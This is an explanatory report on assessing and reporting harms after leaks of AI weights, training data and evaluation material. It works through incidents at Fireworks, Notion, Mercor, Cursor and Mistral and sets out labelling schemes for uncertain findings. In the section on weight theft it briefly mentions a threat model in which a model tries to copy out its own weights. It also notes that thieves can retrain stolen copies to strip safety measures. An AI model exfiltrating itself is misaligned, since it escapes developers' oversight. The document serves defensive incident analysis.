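# Reporting known, inferred and unassessed harms after AI model-weight or data leaks

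## What can leak from an AI developer, and why the harm is only partly known

An AI developer has files that other people want, such as the trained model, its training data, and the tests used to evaluate it. A leak happens when these files reach people who have no right to them, through a break-in, a misconfigured system, or an employee who passes them on. The developer then has to tell its customers, regulators and often the public what harm the leak did, usually within days or weeks, when its investigators have read only some of the logs and know little about where the copies went.

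The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people unprotected. A company with a leak to report faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Weights, training data and evaluation material

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats the copying of weights as its own category of harm for this reason. Unlike sabotage or misuse inside a company, unauthorised copying puts the model on machines the company does not control. A thief can retrain the copy to remove its safety measures, use it to speed up rival AI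 research, or misuse it on a large scale. A weight leak can therefore hurt people with no connection to the developer, as well as the developer, which paid for the training. Leaks of "helpful-only" variants, which companies keep for internal work without the public product's safety filters, are worse because a thief would have few safety measures left to remove.

Training data is the text, code, images and records from which a model learns. A leak mostly hurts the people whose words are in the data, and how badly depends on what they typed. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lost such records in the autumn of 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that they were logs of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not switched on privacy mode and whose data could therefore be used for training. Cursor said the logs came from under 0.05% of its users. Some logs contained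 access credentials in plain text, which affected under 0.01% of customers. The credentials did damage far out of proportion to the number of customers affected because they gave access to other systems.

Evaluation material means the test questions, answers, grading rules and tools used to measure what a model can do or whether it is safe. Once leaked answers circulate, a later model may learn them in training, and its high score is then weak evidence of its ability or safety. Anyone who relies on that score, such as a customer or regulator, may trust a model that nobody has properly tested. Leaked tests for dangerous abilities carry a further risk because the questions and model answers can themselves contain hazardous knowledge.

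A single leak can include more than one of these kinds of material. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group advertised code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and model delivery. The benchmarking code counts as evaluation material. The rest is source code, which could show a rival how Mistral builds its models without giving the rival a model.

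### From exposure to harm

Several steps separate exposure from harm to a person. Exposure means that an unauthorised person could have reached the material, whether or not anyone did. Access means that someone did reach it. Exfiltration means that someone copied it out of its owner's control. Publication, use and finally harm to somebody may follow.

The Cursor case includes nearly all of them. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other firms, and Fireworks exposed it. An attacker used the key to open a storage area that the two companies shared, and copied the session logs. Instead of publishing the logs, the attacker used the credentials in them to get into more of Cursor's tools. On 29 October, a tampered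 copy of a popular coding extension appeared on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

At most 5,000 users received the software. The number harmed may be much lower, because programming errors apparently kept the malicious part from working on many Windows and Mac computers, as TecnoAndroid reported. So even in this case, where every earlier step is unusually well documented, only an upper bound on the harm is known.

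Each step needs its own evidence because one can happen without the next. In April 2026, members of a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. They used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, they used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. There was unauthorized access and use, but no known injury to anyone. Access through a login is also a much smaller loss than a copy of the weights, because a company can close a login. There was no evidence that the weights had been exfiltrated, so the breach did not justify a claim that the model itself had leaked.

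The step from copying to publication is just as uncertain. TeamPCP wanted no more than $25,000 for the Mistral files, promised them to a single buyer, and threatened to post everything for free if nobody bought within a week. Had an exclusive sale gone through quietly, outsiders would have had nothing to see, which is why the absence of a public copy is poor evidence that nobody has one. (Both sides had an interest in how the haul looked, too. The sellers gained by talking it up. Mistral confirmed a compromise but maintained that the files lay outside its core code repositories.)

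A genuine file on a public forum proves that somebody copied it, but not who did, when, or how many other copies exist. Four months after the May theft from Mistral, code that looked much like the stolen files was on sale, and Mistral denied a new breach (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). The resemblance alone doesn't show whether the old files were being resold or someone had stolen from the same repositories again.

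### Why part of the harm stays unknown

Some of the ignorance is temporary and goes away with work. Some of it is built into the kind of thing that leaked.

Nobody can recall a leaked file once it has been copied. Notion, which makes workspace software, also used Fireworks, where the break-ins dated from October. On 3 November 2026 Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted every file it kept there, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Deletion was sensible because it leaves the next intruder nothing to take, but it doesn't affect copies already taken. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but there is no equivalent fix for a set of weights or a person's chat history.

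A copy that runs elsewhere also sends nothing back to its developer. By contrast, criminals who hijack a company's account with an AI provider run up that company's bill, so the victim finds out. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) relays findings from Google's investigators of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and of totals reaching $1 million at some organisations before they cut the intruders off. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines covers the running costs himself, and the developer has no bill or request log to reveal the use and no account to close. A lack of visible misuse after a weight theft is therefore very weak evidence that the thief is doing nothing.

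Misuse can also come long after a leak. Most of the Cursor logs were about a year old when the attacker found credentials in them that still worked. The group that got into Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, had help from information in an earlier leak at Mercor, another AI company. Anyone assessing the Mercor leak could hardly have listed access to Mythos among its effects. Stolen weights can become more or less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and a thief could apply newer techniques to an old copy. But an old model loses its value to a thief once anyone can download a better one.

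Logs may also be unavailable because the system never recorded the relevant event or deleted the record on schedule, or because the record belongs to someone else. One of the October break-ins at Fireworks came through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Notion, which had users to warn, was a customer of Fireworks and so one step further from the provider where the break-in began. It learned of the incident from Fireworks on 2 November, more than a week after that break-in. Greig quotes Notion's account of a further warning on 6 November that intruders "may have accessed potential customer data".

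### Four labels for what is known

A report on a leak has to keep several states of knowledge apart, and four labels do most of the work.

A confirmed effect is one that named evidence shows has happened. For example, Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that intruders obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion had the list of affected data as evidence.

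An inferred effect is a consequence that investigators judge likely or unlikely from evidence, without direct proof. In 2024 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, detected unauthorised access to its Spaces service. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* quotes the company's "suspicions" that the intruders could have reached some of the secrets (keys and tokens) that users stored there. The company inferred this possible exposure from the intrusion it had detected.

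An unassessed effect is a possible consequence that nobody has yet examined. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in July, after an intrusion by models that OpenAI (2026) was evaluating. At the time, Hugging Face was still determining whether the incident had affected partner or customer data, so any effects on records it had not yet checked were unassessed.

An undetermined effect is a possible consequence that someone investigated without reaching an answer. For example, most of the Notion transcripts carry no author's name or workspace identifier, and when Notion investigated, it could not tell which customer most of them came from.

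People often confuse the last two labels because they say "we don't know" for both, but "nobody has looked" and "we looked and cannot tell" call for different responses. Readers can fairly ask when investigators will get to material that nobody has examined. When investigators have looked and cannot tell, more hours on the same files may never help. Suppose someone once pasted a password into a Notion chat. If the transcripts were merely unassessed, it might be reasonable to wait for a letter. But most of them cannot be matched to a customer, so the letter may never come, and it is prudent to change the password now. If a report lists both states as "unknown", this person cannot tell that waiting may be useless, and readers cannot tell whether the company has finished looking or has not started.

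The labels don't measure how serious an effect is, and any of them can change. On 2 November, the reassuring inference was that the Fireworks incident had affected only Notion's synthetic test data. By 6 November, real customer records were possibly involved, and on 8 November Notion had confirmation that they had been stolen.

### The public record of lost weights

The public record of weight theft includes only the thefts that companies noticed and disclosed. For the reasons above, the actual number may be much higher.

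It also mixes theft by intruders with leaks by people who had permission to hold the weights. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on employees and contractors who might copy a model, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group. They add a third possibility, that a model might try to copy out its own weights. The difference between intruders and authorised people matters when assessing the damage, because an intruder's session in the logs is itself a sign of a breach, while an authorised person's entries look like normal work. If the developer has given the weights to many recipients, it may not even know whose copy leaked.

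Fireworks, which hosts customers' AI models, disclosed a breach by intruders in late 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) both reported that the company's first public notice, on 9 October, confirmed only that intruders had reached secrets, and that the company had detected no access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, Fireworks disclosed that for a limited set of accounts the breach had "impacted" what it called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". These were models that customers kept on the platform, and the losses Fireworks described did not include any leading laboratory's own flagship model.

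It is less clear what happened to the weights. "Impacted" could mean that intruders opened the files or that they copied them out. 林 writes that the intruders *accessed* the weights. 杨 writes in a heading that the weights leaked, but in a sentence just below it that intruders accessed them. Based on the available wording, access to the weights is confirmed and exfiltration is a fair inference.

"Incomplete" is also ambiguous. 杨 translates it as "unfinished" and 林 as "not whole". A thief could run a model whose training was unfinished and continue training it, but a file with missing pieces might be useless.

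The accounts also disagree about which break-in reached the models. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), written by Bloomberg reporters, attributes the loss of the weights to the break-in in early October. If that is right, the first notice did not include it. The two Chinese reports list the weights among the losses from the whole episode, so they may instead have been taken in the break-in of 24 October, two weeks after that notice. In that case, the notice was accurate when Fireworks published it. In November Fireworks was still investigating and did not rule out finding more.

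## Establishing what was taken

An organisation can avoid vague words like Fireworks' "impacted" by keeping an inventory of losses from the first day. Each row covers one body of material, such as a set of weights or a folder of test answers. Separate columns record what the intruders could reach, what they opened, what they copied, who owns the material, and which systems and dates nobody has reviewed.

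### Preserving the evidence

A US Defense Department contract clause offers a good template for the first days after a leak. The clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), is part of the DFARS, the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The department puts it in contracts with companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information. It doesn't apply to a commercial model's weights just because they are valuable, but any developer could follow the sequence of steps it sets out.

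A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must search for evidence of compromise and identify the computers, servers, user accounts and specific data involved. It must also report to the department within 72 hours of discovery, usually before it knows what it lost. The clause defines "compromise" to include cases where unauthorised copying "may have occurred", so the contractor doesn't have to prove copying before it reports. Under the surrounding rules, *Subpart 204.73*, officials may not treat a report by itself as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, which removes one motive for delay.

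The contractor must then preserve images (exact copies of a machine's storage) of every system it knows the incident affected, along with the relevant monitoring records and captured network traffic. It must keep them for at least 90 days after submitting the report, so that the department can request them or decline. In practice, the contractor has to preserve this evidence before making repairs, because wiping and reinstalling a server removes the intruders but also the traces that would show which files they opened.

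Ninety days is a minimum, and for AI leaks it looks short. In March 2026, criminals planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. Security researchers came across data from that attack on the dark web in August, according to a notice from Autodesk, which makes design software. A company that reported the attack at the end of March and erased its images after 90 days would have done so around the end of June. It would have had no images left to check the August files against. (The files mention Autodesk, which investigated and found "no indication of impact" to its systems or data.)

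Under the clause, the contractor gathers the evidence. If the department decides to assess the damage, its contracting officer asks for the preserved material and the department judges what the loss means. (US intelligence agencies have a separate directive for such assessments, ICD 732.) This division of labour is sensible because a contractor knows its own servers and the department knows what an adversary could do with the files. A developer that loses its own weights usually does both jobs, and it has an obvious interest in finding little damage. This is another reason to keep the images, so that somebody else can repeat the work later.

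### Filling in the inventory

**What the intruders could reach.** Investigators start with every account and machine that the intruders controlled, and list everything those accounts had permission to open, whether or not anyone seems to have opened it. The defence clause also requires contractors to check other systems on the network that the intruders may have accessed, beyond the machines in the original incident. This list is an upper bound on the loss. It can grow, because any password in a reachable file opens another system, as those in the Cursor session logs did. It should also include material that should not have been there, such as an old backup or data that a supplier had promised to delete.

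Investigators need records of events to establish what intruders opened or copied, and a first search of those records can miss some events. Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, at first identified a limited group of customers whose stored settings the intruders had compromised. It then looked for more signs of the attackers and checked a broader set of network requests and log entries showing when someone had read those settings. This second search found a small number of additional accounts compromised in the same incident.

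The weights of a large model take up very large files, so a full copy should appear in traffic records as a large outbound transfer, if anyone kept those records. The answers to a benchmark may take up less space than a photograph. A log that shows no large transfers can therefore be decent evidence that nobody copied the weights, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone copied the answers.

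A genuine file that attackers publish is evidence and belongs in the "copied" column, but their claims about what else they took need a separate column. In June 2026, somebody offered what was supposedly a large set of Notion's data for sale. *Security update (July ‘26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that Notion investigated with an outside partner and found the materials to be fabricated. Other claims remain unresolved, such as a hacking group's statement in August that it had stolen nearly a million files from Uber Freight, Uber's logistics subsidiary. *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil) reports that Uber Freight confirmed that attackers had got into some of its systems but did not verify the claim about the files.

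**Whose material it was.** The company that lost a file is often not the one the loss will hurt, and counting the people affected takes time. Uber lost drivers' personal data through Fireworks. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* gives a total of 7,870 drivers in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, with the Illinois figure still pending. The Russian business magazine Инк puts the number of drivers whom Uber is notifying at nearly 150,000. Both figures can be right, since the smaller one covers only three states. But anyone who took it for the full count would have been wrong by a factor of about 19, so a report should always state what a partial count covers.

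The column for what nobody has reviewed is the easiest to leave out, because it records work the organisation hasn't done. It should name systems and dates, since readers can't tell from "investigation ongoing" where the gaps are. The following inventory is for an invented developer that found intruders in a staff account on 3 June.

| Material | Owner | Could reach | Opened | Copied | Not reviewed |
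|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | Yes | Yes, on 3 June (storage log) | No large transfer in traffic records for 1–5 June | Traffic records for 20–31 May |
| Customer chats | 40 business customers | Yes | Cannot tell: the system keeps no record of reads | Cannot tell | Nothing left to review |
| Benchmark answers | An outside testing institute | Yes | Not examined | Not examined | All logs |

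The developer can't yet rule out the loss of anything on this list, but for different reasons. More work could establish whether the benchmark answers were taken, but probably not whether the chats were. The chance of settling the question for the weights is somewhere in between. The traffic records for early June are reassuring, but if the intruders already had the account in May, they could have taken the weights before the fortnight the developer checked.

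### What a fruitless search is worth

When investigators search for signs of copying and find none, the strength of this evidence against copying depends on how likely the search was to detect copying if it had happened.

Let *p* be the chance of copying as it seemed before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would have found the copying if it happened. The chance of copying after finding nothing is then

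p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The top line is the chance that copying happened and the search missed it. The bottom line is the chance that the search found nothing, whether because it missed the copying or because there was none.

The value of *s* is review coverage multiplied by detection. Review coverage is the share of the relevant systems, logs, files and dates that investigators have examined. Detection is the chance that they would recognise a trace of copying in what they examined. With coverage of 0.6 and detection of 0.9, *s* is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

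If the prior chance of copying is 0.30, then intruders copied the material in 300 of 1,000 incidents like this one. The search detects the copying in 162 of those and misses it in 138. In the other 700, nothing was copied and the search correctly finds nothing. The search therefore finds nothing in 838 incidents, including the 138 where the material was copied. The chance that the material was copied when the search finds nothing is 138 out of 838, or about 0.16.

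| Search | *s* | Chance of copying after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0.30 |
| Coverage 0.6, detection 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Coverage 0.6, perfect detection | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Full coverage, detection 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

A company that has reviewed nothing can truthfully announce that it has found no evidence of copying, but the announcement should not change readers' estimate of whether copying occurred. If the company has reviewed 60% of its logs and found nothing, perfect detection would lower the chance that copying occurred only from 0.16 to 0.15, because nearly all the remaining risk is in the logs that nobody has opened. If analysts detect 90% of the copying recorded in the logs they review, they would have to review about 98% of the logs to bring the chance down to 0.05.

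These inputs are illustrative, and *p* is a judgement. Investigators can't look it up in a table of past leaks, so they have to weigh factors such as how long the intruders were inside and what they seemed to want. The choice of *p* matters a good deal. With the same search (*s* = 0.54), a prior of 0.10 falls to about 0.05, while one of 0.60 falls only to about 0.41. Two honest people can read the same logs and disagree by that much, so a report should give its *p* along with its result, or at least the coverage so that readers can supply their own *p*.

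Multiplying coverage by detection also assumes that a trace is as likely to be in the reviewed part as in the rest. It often isn't. Investigators tend to start with the machines where they saw the intruders, which makes an early search better than its coverage suggests. On the other hand, intruders may have deleted the logs on exactly the machines they used most. And coverage can be high overall but zero where it counts. If the server with the weights is among the unreviewed 40%, then *s* for the weights is close to zero, however thorough the work elsewhere. The calculation is only useful when done separately for each row of the inventory. (It also assumes that investigators never mistake innocent activity for copying, which is a smaller worry when they have reported finding nothing.)

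### When a supplier has the evidence

Many AI companies also keep material with suppliers, who hold the logs that would show whether it was copied. A customer can search its own systems for a month and learn almost nothing about what intruders copied from the supplier, so its *s* for that loss is near zero until the supplier shares its records.

DFARS 252.204-7012 deals with this by contract. A contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider must ensure that the provider meets the same requirements for reporting, preserving images, giving forensic access and supporting a damage assessment. Subcontractors report directly to the Department of Defense, so it hears from the company that has the logs, and they pass the report number up the chain to the main contractor.

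A commercial customer of a breached company is entitled only to the information its contract provides for, and often has to wait for it. An intruder exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, in an incident that began on 9 November 2025. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI told its users the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*. OpenAI could then list what the dataset contained, including names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with API accounts. OpenAI said in its notice that it had found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's environment. It was in a good position to check its own systems, but it depended on Mixpanel to learn how much data had been exported.

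### Mercor

It was harder to establish what was taken in the breach at Mercor in spring 2026. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A leak there could expose the secrets of several competing laboratories at once, along with the experts' personal records.

Mercor confirmed little. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" caught up in the LiteLLM attack, and an outside forensic investigation was under way (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not respond to specific questions about claims by the extortion gang Lapsus$.

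Lapsus$ said it had as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples, including what looked like internal Slack messages and two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples prove that someone copied those items, but not that Lapsus$ had four terabytes of data.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These add up to a little over four terabytes, but that doesn't confirm the total, because someone selling the data could choose figures that add up. The article also states that Mercor found that the breach had exposed about four terabytes, but the next sentence attributes the breakdown to court filings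 and the hackers. Two days earlier, Mercor had not been answering questions about the hackers' claims. Unless Mercor has confirmed the figure, it belongs with the attackers' claims, even if it appears in a court filing, because a plaintiff can repeat what the hackers posted.

The period to search was also uncertain. The Next Web reports that the tampered versions of LiteLLM were available for roughly 40 minutes, while Nolan says only that they were removed within hours. A company deciding which machines to examine would be wise to use the longer period.

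Mercor's customers reacted in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and said nothing publicly. OpenAI said that it was investigating and had not paused its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure when The Next Web published its article on 4 April. These reactions do not establish what each company lost. A careful customer might stop sending data to a breached supplier before knowing anything about its own losses, and another might carry on because stopping is expensive. The Next Web reported that the intruders may have obtained the laboratories' criteria for selecting data, their instructions for labelling it and their training strategies, but none of the three companies confirmed this.

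The later evidence is more about the leak's consequences than about what was taken. The first class action came on 1 April, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, counts at least seven. It lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. The plaintiffs' complaints about how Mercor collected and shared such data are allegations. The files that researchers found in August came from the same LiteLLM attack and included passwords and other credentials for multiple organisations, but Autodesk's notice about them does not mention Mercor. The most specific sign that anyone used Mercor's data is the episode recounted earlier, in which information from the leak helped a Discord group get into Anthropic's Mythos model. None of this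 evidence confirms that four terabytes were taken, or shows whether they included a laboratory's training methods.

### Fireworks and Notion

With Fireworks there is much more to go on, because several of its customers published dates of their own.

Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October 2026 and published a notice on 9 October. The intruders had used internal company credentials to reach secrets stored for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic (the requests users send to a model and the answers it returns).

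Fireworks made that statement three days into an investigation, and four days later it no longer held for personal information. Fireworks had told Uber on 9 October that intruders had used the stolen credentials to get into Uber's account. On 13 October, as Gil reports from Uber's filing in California, Uber determined that they had accessed its data, including drivers' personal information. Fireworks may well have been truthful on the 9th, but readers could not tell whether "no evidence" came from a search of every customer account or from a quick look at a few. If it came from a quick look, the statement was worth very little.

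In its revised account of 9 November, Fireworks added account and billing information to the losses, along with the datasets and incomplete models. 杨 lists slightly more exact categories: descriptive records such as the names and creation times of customers' resources, billing records without card numbers, and, for a few customers, secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights. A fragment might be a few rows or most of the file. None of these accounts gives the number of models, their size, or any transfer record that would show whether the weights left Fireworks' control.

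The second break-in, through the cloud provider, began on 23 October. The intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, and Fireworks detected them that day. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

Reports disagree about which of the two break-ins reached the weights. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes the loss of the datasets and incomplete weights to the second, while Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) and Claims Journal attribute it to the first. The bulletin's wording favours the first. Fireworks recalls what it knew when it published the October notice, then introduces the losses with "Since then, we discovered". It goes on to describe the second break-in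 as leading to "additional customer data impact", which would be an odd phrase if the datasets and models had been taken only then. Uber's dates also suggest the first break-in, at least for customer data, because Uber had found its loss 11 days before the intruders reached the development machines. The October notice therefore probably came out after the intruders had reached some customers' models.

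Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), revised on 12 November, gives the dates of the two warnings and the events around them. The first warning came on the evening of 2 November and concerned only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the morning of 3 November and deleted its data there on 4 November, a day later than earlier reports said. The second warning, about possible customer data, came on 6 November. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted the customers involved on 9 November.

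Notion received its first warning nine days after the second break-in, and heard four days later that customer data might be involved. Its first analysis was probably correct about the files it examined. But Fireworks had identified only a small part of what the intruders had accessed, and even careful analysis of that part could not show what else they had accessed.

The deletion on 4 November erased files at Fireworks that would have helped Notion two days later, when it needed to know which customer records had been there. Notion does not mention having kept a copy, and it identified the transcripts from the dataset that Fireworks supplied on the 8th. A customer in this position would do better to image the files before deleting them, which adds little delay.

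Notion's notice contains nothing about lost weights. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to sort chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The transcripts came from Insights. Notion calls them "unattributable" for the vast majority of affected workspaces because they lack labels. But it contacted affected customers and lets them retrieve the data inside their workspaces, so it must have matched at least some transcripts to their owners. It may have compared them with its own records, but the notice does not explain the method. "Unattributable" is best read as describing the stolen file and how much a thief could learn from the labels. The text of a chat may still identify its author. Notion also found working access keys to its own service in the messages and revoked them on 11 November, according to Infobae.

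By Notion's account, Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data. An inventory based on that contract would have omitted chat transcripts, and no review of logs would have caught the omission in advance. KIberblick quotes Notion's help page as saying that the company learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks said that it had detected no impact on its inference services, which by default keep no data. Both statements could be true if the transcripts were stored outside those services, but Notion's notice does not explain why Fireworks had them.

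## Sorting effects into confirmed, inferred and unassessed

An inventory records what happened to the files, but a harm report also has to cover how the loss affected people and organisations. Each effect needs to be labelled confirmed, inferred, unassessed or undetermined. Developers can borrow much from the schemes that security researchers, government agencies and intelligence analysts already use to sort uncertain findings, though none of these schemes distinguishes all four categories.

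### What the existing schemes offer

VERIS is a shared vocabulary for recording security incidents, which the telecoms company Verizon uses in its research on breaches. Its field for whether an incident disclosed non-public data has four possible values: Yes, Potentially, No and Unknown. VERIS's *Security Attributes* reserves Yes for incidents with some indication that an unauthorised person actually viewed or accessed the data. A stolen laptop counts as Potentially if it was unencrypted and No if it was encrypted. Private data posted on a public website by mistake counts as Potentially unless there is evidence that someone saw it. A report of the mistake from an outsider is such evidence, so it changes the answer to Yes.

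An answer can therefore change as evidence emerges. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives the example of a lost laptop holding 16 unencrypted personal records. It records disclosure as "Potentially", to be changed to "Yes" if the data turns up on the web or in a fraud. It lists the overall impact as "Unknown", which keeps the question of disclosure separate from that of harm.

The scheme fits model weights less well. An intruder can learn something by reading customer chats, but a weight file shows a reader only numbers, so the harm comes from copying it. VERIS's "Yes" doesn't require copying. "Potentially" is also very broad, since it can cover both a lost envelope and a server where intruders spent a month. The VERIS database's label file, *vcdb-labels.json*, includes a separate confidence rating (high, medium, low or none), which helps a little. Leaks that stay at "Potentially" can also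 be missing from published breach counts, because Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure.

US federal agencies have one hour to notify the government's central response team once their own security staff identify an incident. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) tell them to give a best estimate and send updates later. An agency describes what happened to its data by choosing from eight categories, and it can choose several. Six of them are for actual losses or destruction, such as "proprietary information breach", which covers trade secrets and would fit stolen weights. The remaining two are for agencies that have not established a loss:

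- **No impact**, which means that the agency knows of no effect on its data.
- **Suspected but not identified**, for an agency that suspects it has lost data, or access to data, but can't directly confirm it.

An official box for suspicion is useful because an agency can report early without overstating what it knows. But the box is separate from the categories for specific harms, so an agency that suspects the loss of trade secrets has no way to tick "proprietary information breach, suspected". The definition of "no impact" is worse, because an agency that hasn't checked any logs could truthfully choose it.

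Intelligence analysts have the most developed scheme for expressing likelihood. It is set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts across those agencies must use one of two sets of terms when they express likelihood in words, and the directive strongly discourages mixing the sets.

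| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how strong the basis for that judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. The directive bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence because readers confuse them. A developer following the rule would write: "The intruders are unlikely to have copied the weights. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not reviewed most of the traffic records."

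Separating likelihood from confidence has not worked as well as its designers hoped. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper that ODNI later released, criticises the original 2007 directive for never defining the confidence levels. Agencies wrote their own criteria, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also notes that likelihood and confidence rest on much the same evidence, so some combinations make no sense, such as a judgement, held with low confidence, that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. Evidence weak enough to warrant low confidence cannot justify near certainty. A developer that adopts the scheme should define its own confidence levels and check for contradictory combinations.

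### Who bears the burden when evidence is missing

If a company has deleted the logs that would show whether intruders read a folder of personal records, someone still has to decide whether to treat the records as compromised.

Under the US health-privacy rule, the gap counts against the company. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* sets out a presumption: if anyone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses protected health information in a way the privacy rules don't permit, that is a breach. The organisation can escape the presumption only by demonstrating a "low probability" that the event compromised the information. Its risk assessment must consider at least these four factors:

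1. The nature and extent of the information, including the types of identifiers in it and the likelihood that someone could work out whose it is.
2. Who used the information or received it.
3. Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.
4. How far the organisation has reduced the risk.

There are exceptions for some good-faith mistakes by staff, for accidental disclosures between authorised colleagues, and for recipients who could not reasonably have kept the information. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "low". Without logs, the company can't show that nobody viewed the records, so it has to rely on the other factors. It might succeed if the recipient was a hospital that returned the file unread, but would struggle if the recipient was a criminal gang.

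According to D3Rx's *Breach Risk Assessment*, a guide for medical practices, the four-factor test replaced a "harm threshold" in 2013. The earlier rule was more lenient because it is much easier to argue that nobody will suffer from a disclosure than to show that probably nothing was disclosed.

The federal notification guidelines moved in the same direction. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2015) required a report only when an agency had confirmed a compromise. CISA's current *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, dated April 2017, also require reports on systems that are "potentially compromised", so an agency must now report even when it can't tell what happened.

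Several AI laws instead tie reporting mainly to harm that has already happened. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude that this is true of the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which leaves out near misses. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law likewise limits its category for stolen weights to cases involving death or injury. Under such definitions, a developer that knows somebody copied its weights but knows of no victim may have nothing to report.

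Harm triggers keep regulators and the public from being flooded with reports of incidents that hurt nobody. But they also give companies a reason to keep poor logs, since a company with poor logs will find fewer harms and so report fewer, whereas under a presumption poor logs lead to more reports. This flaw in harm triggers is serious for leaked weights, because the developer usually can't see what a thief does with them.

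A presumption is only a rule about what to do. If a hospital notifies patients because it can't rule out a breach, it has not confirmed that anyone read their records. Its report should keep the label "undetermined" even while the hospital acts as though someone read them.

### What AI incident forms let a reporter mark

The forms that people have designed for AI incidents are better at recording doubt about dates and causes than about harm.

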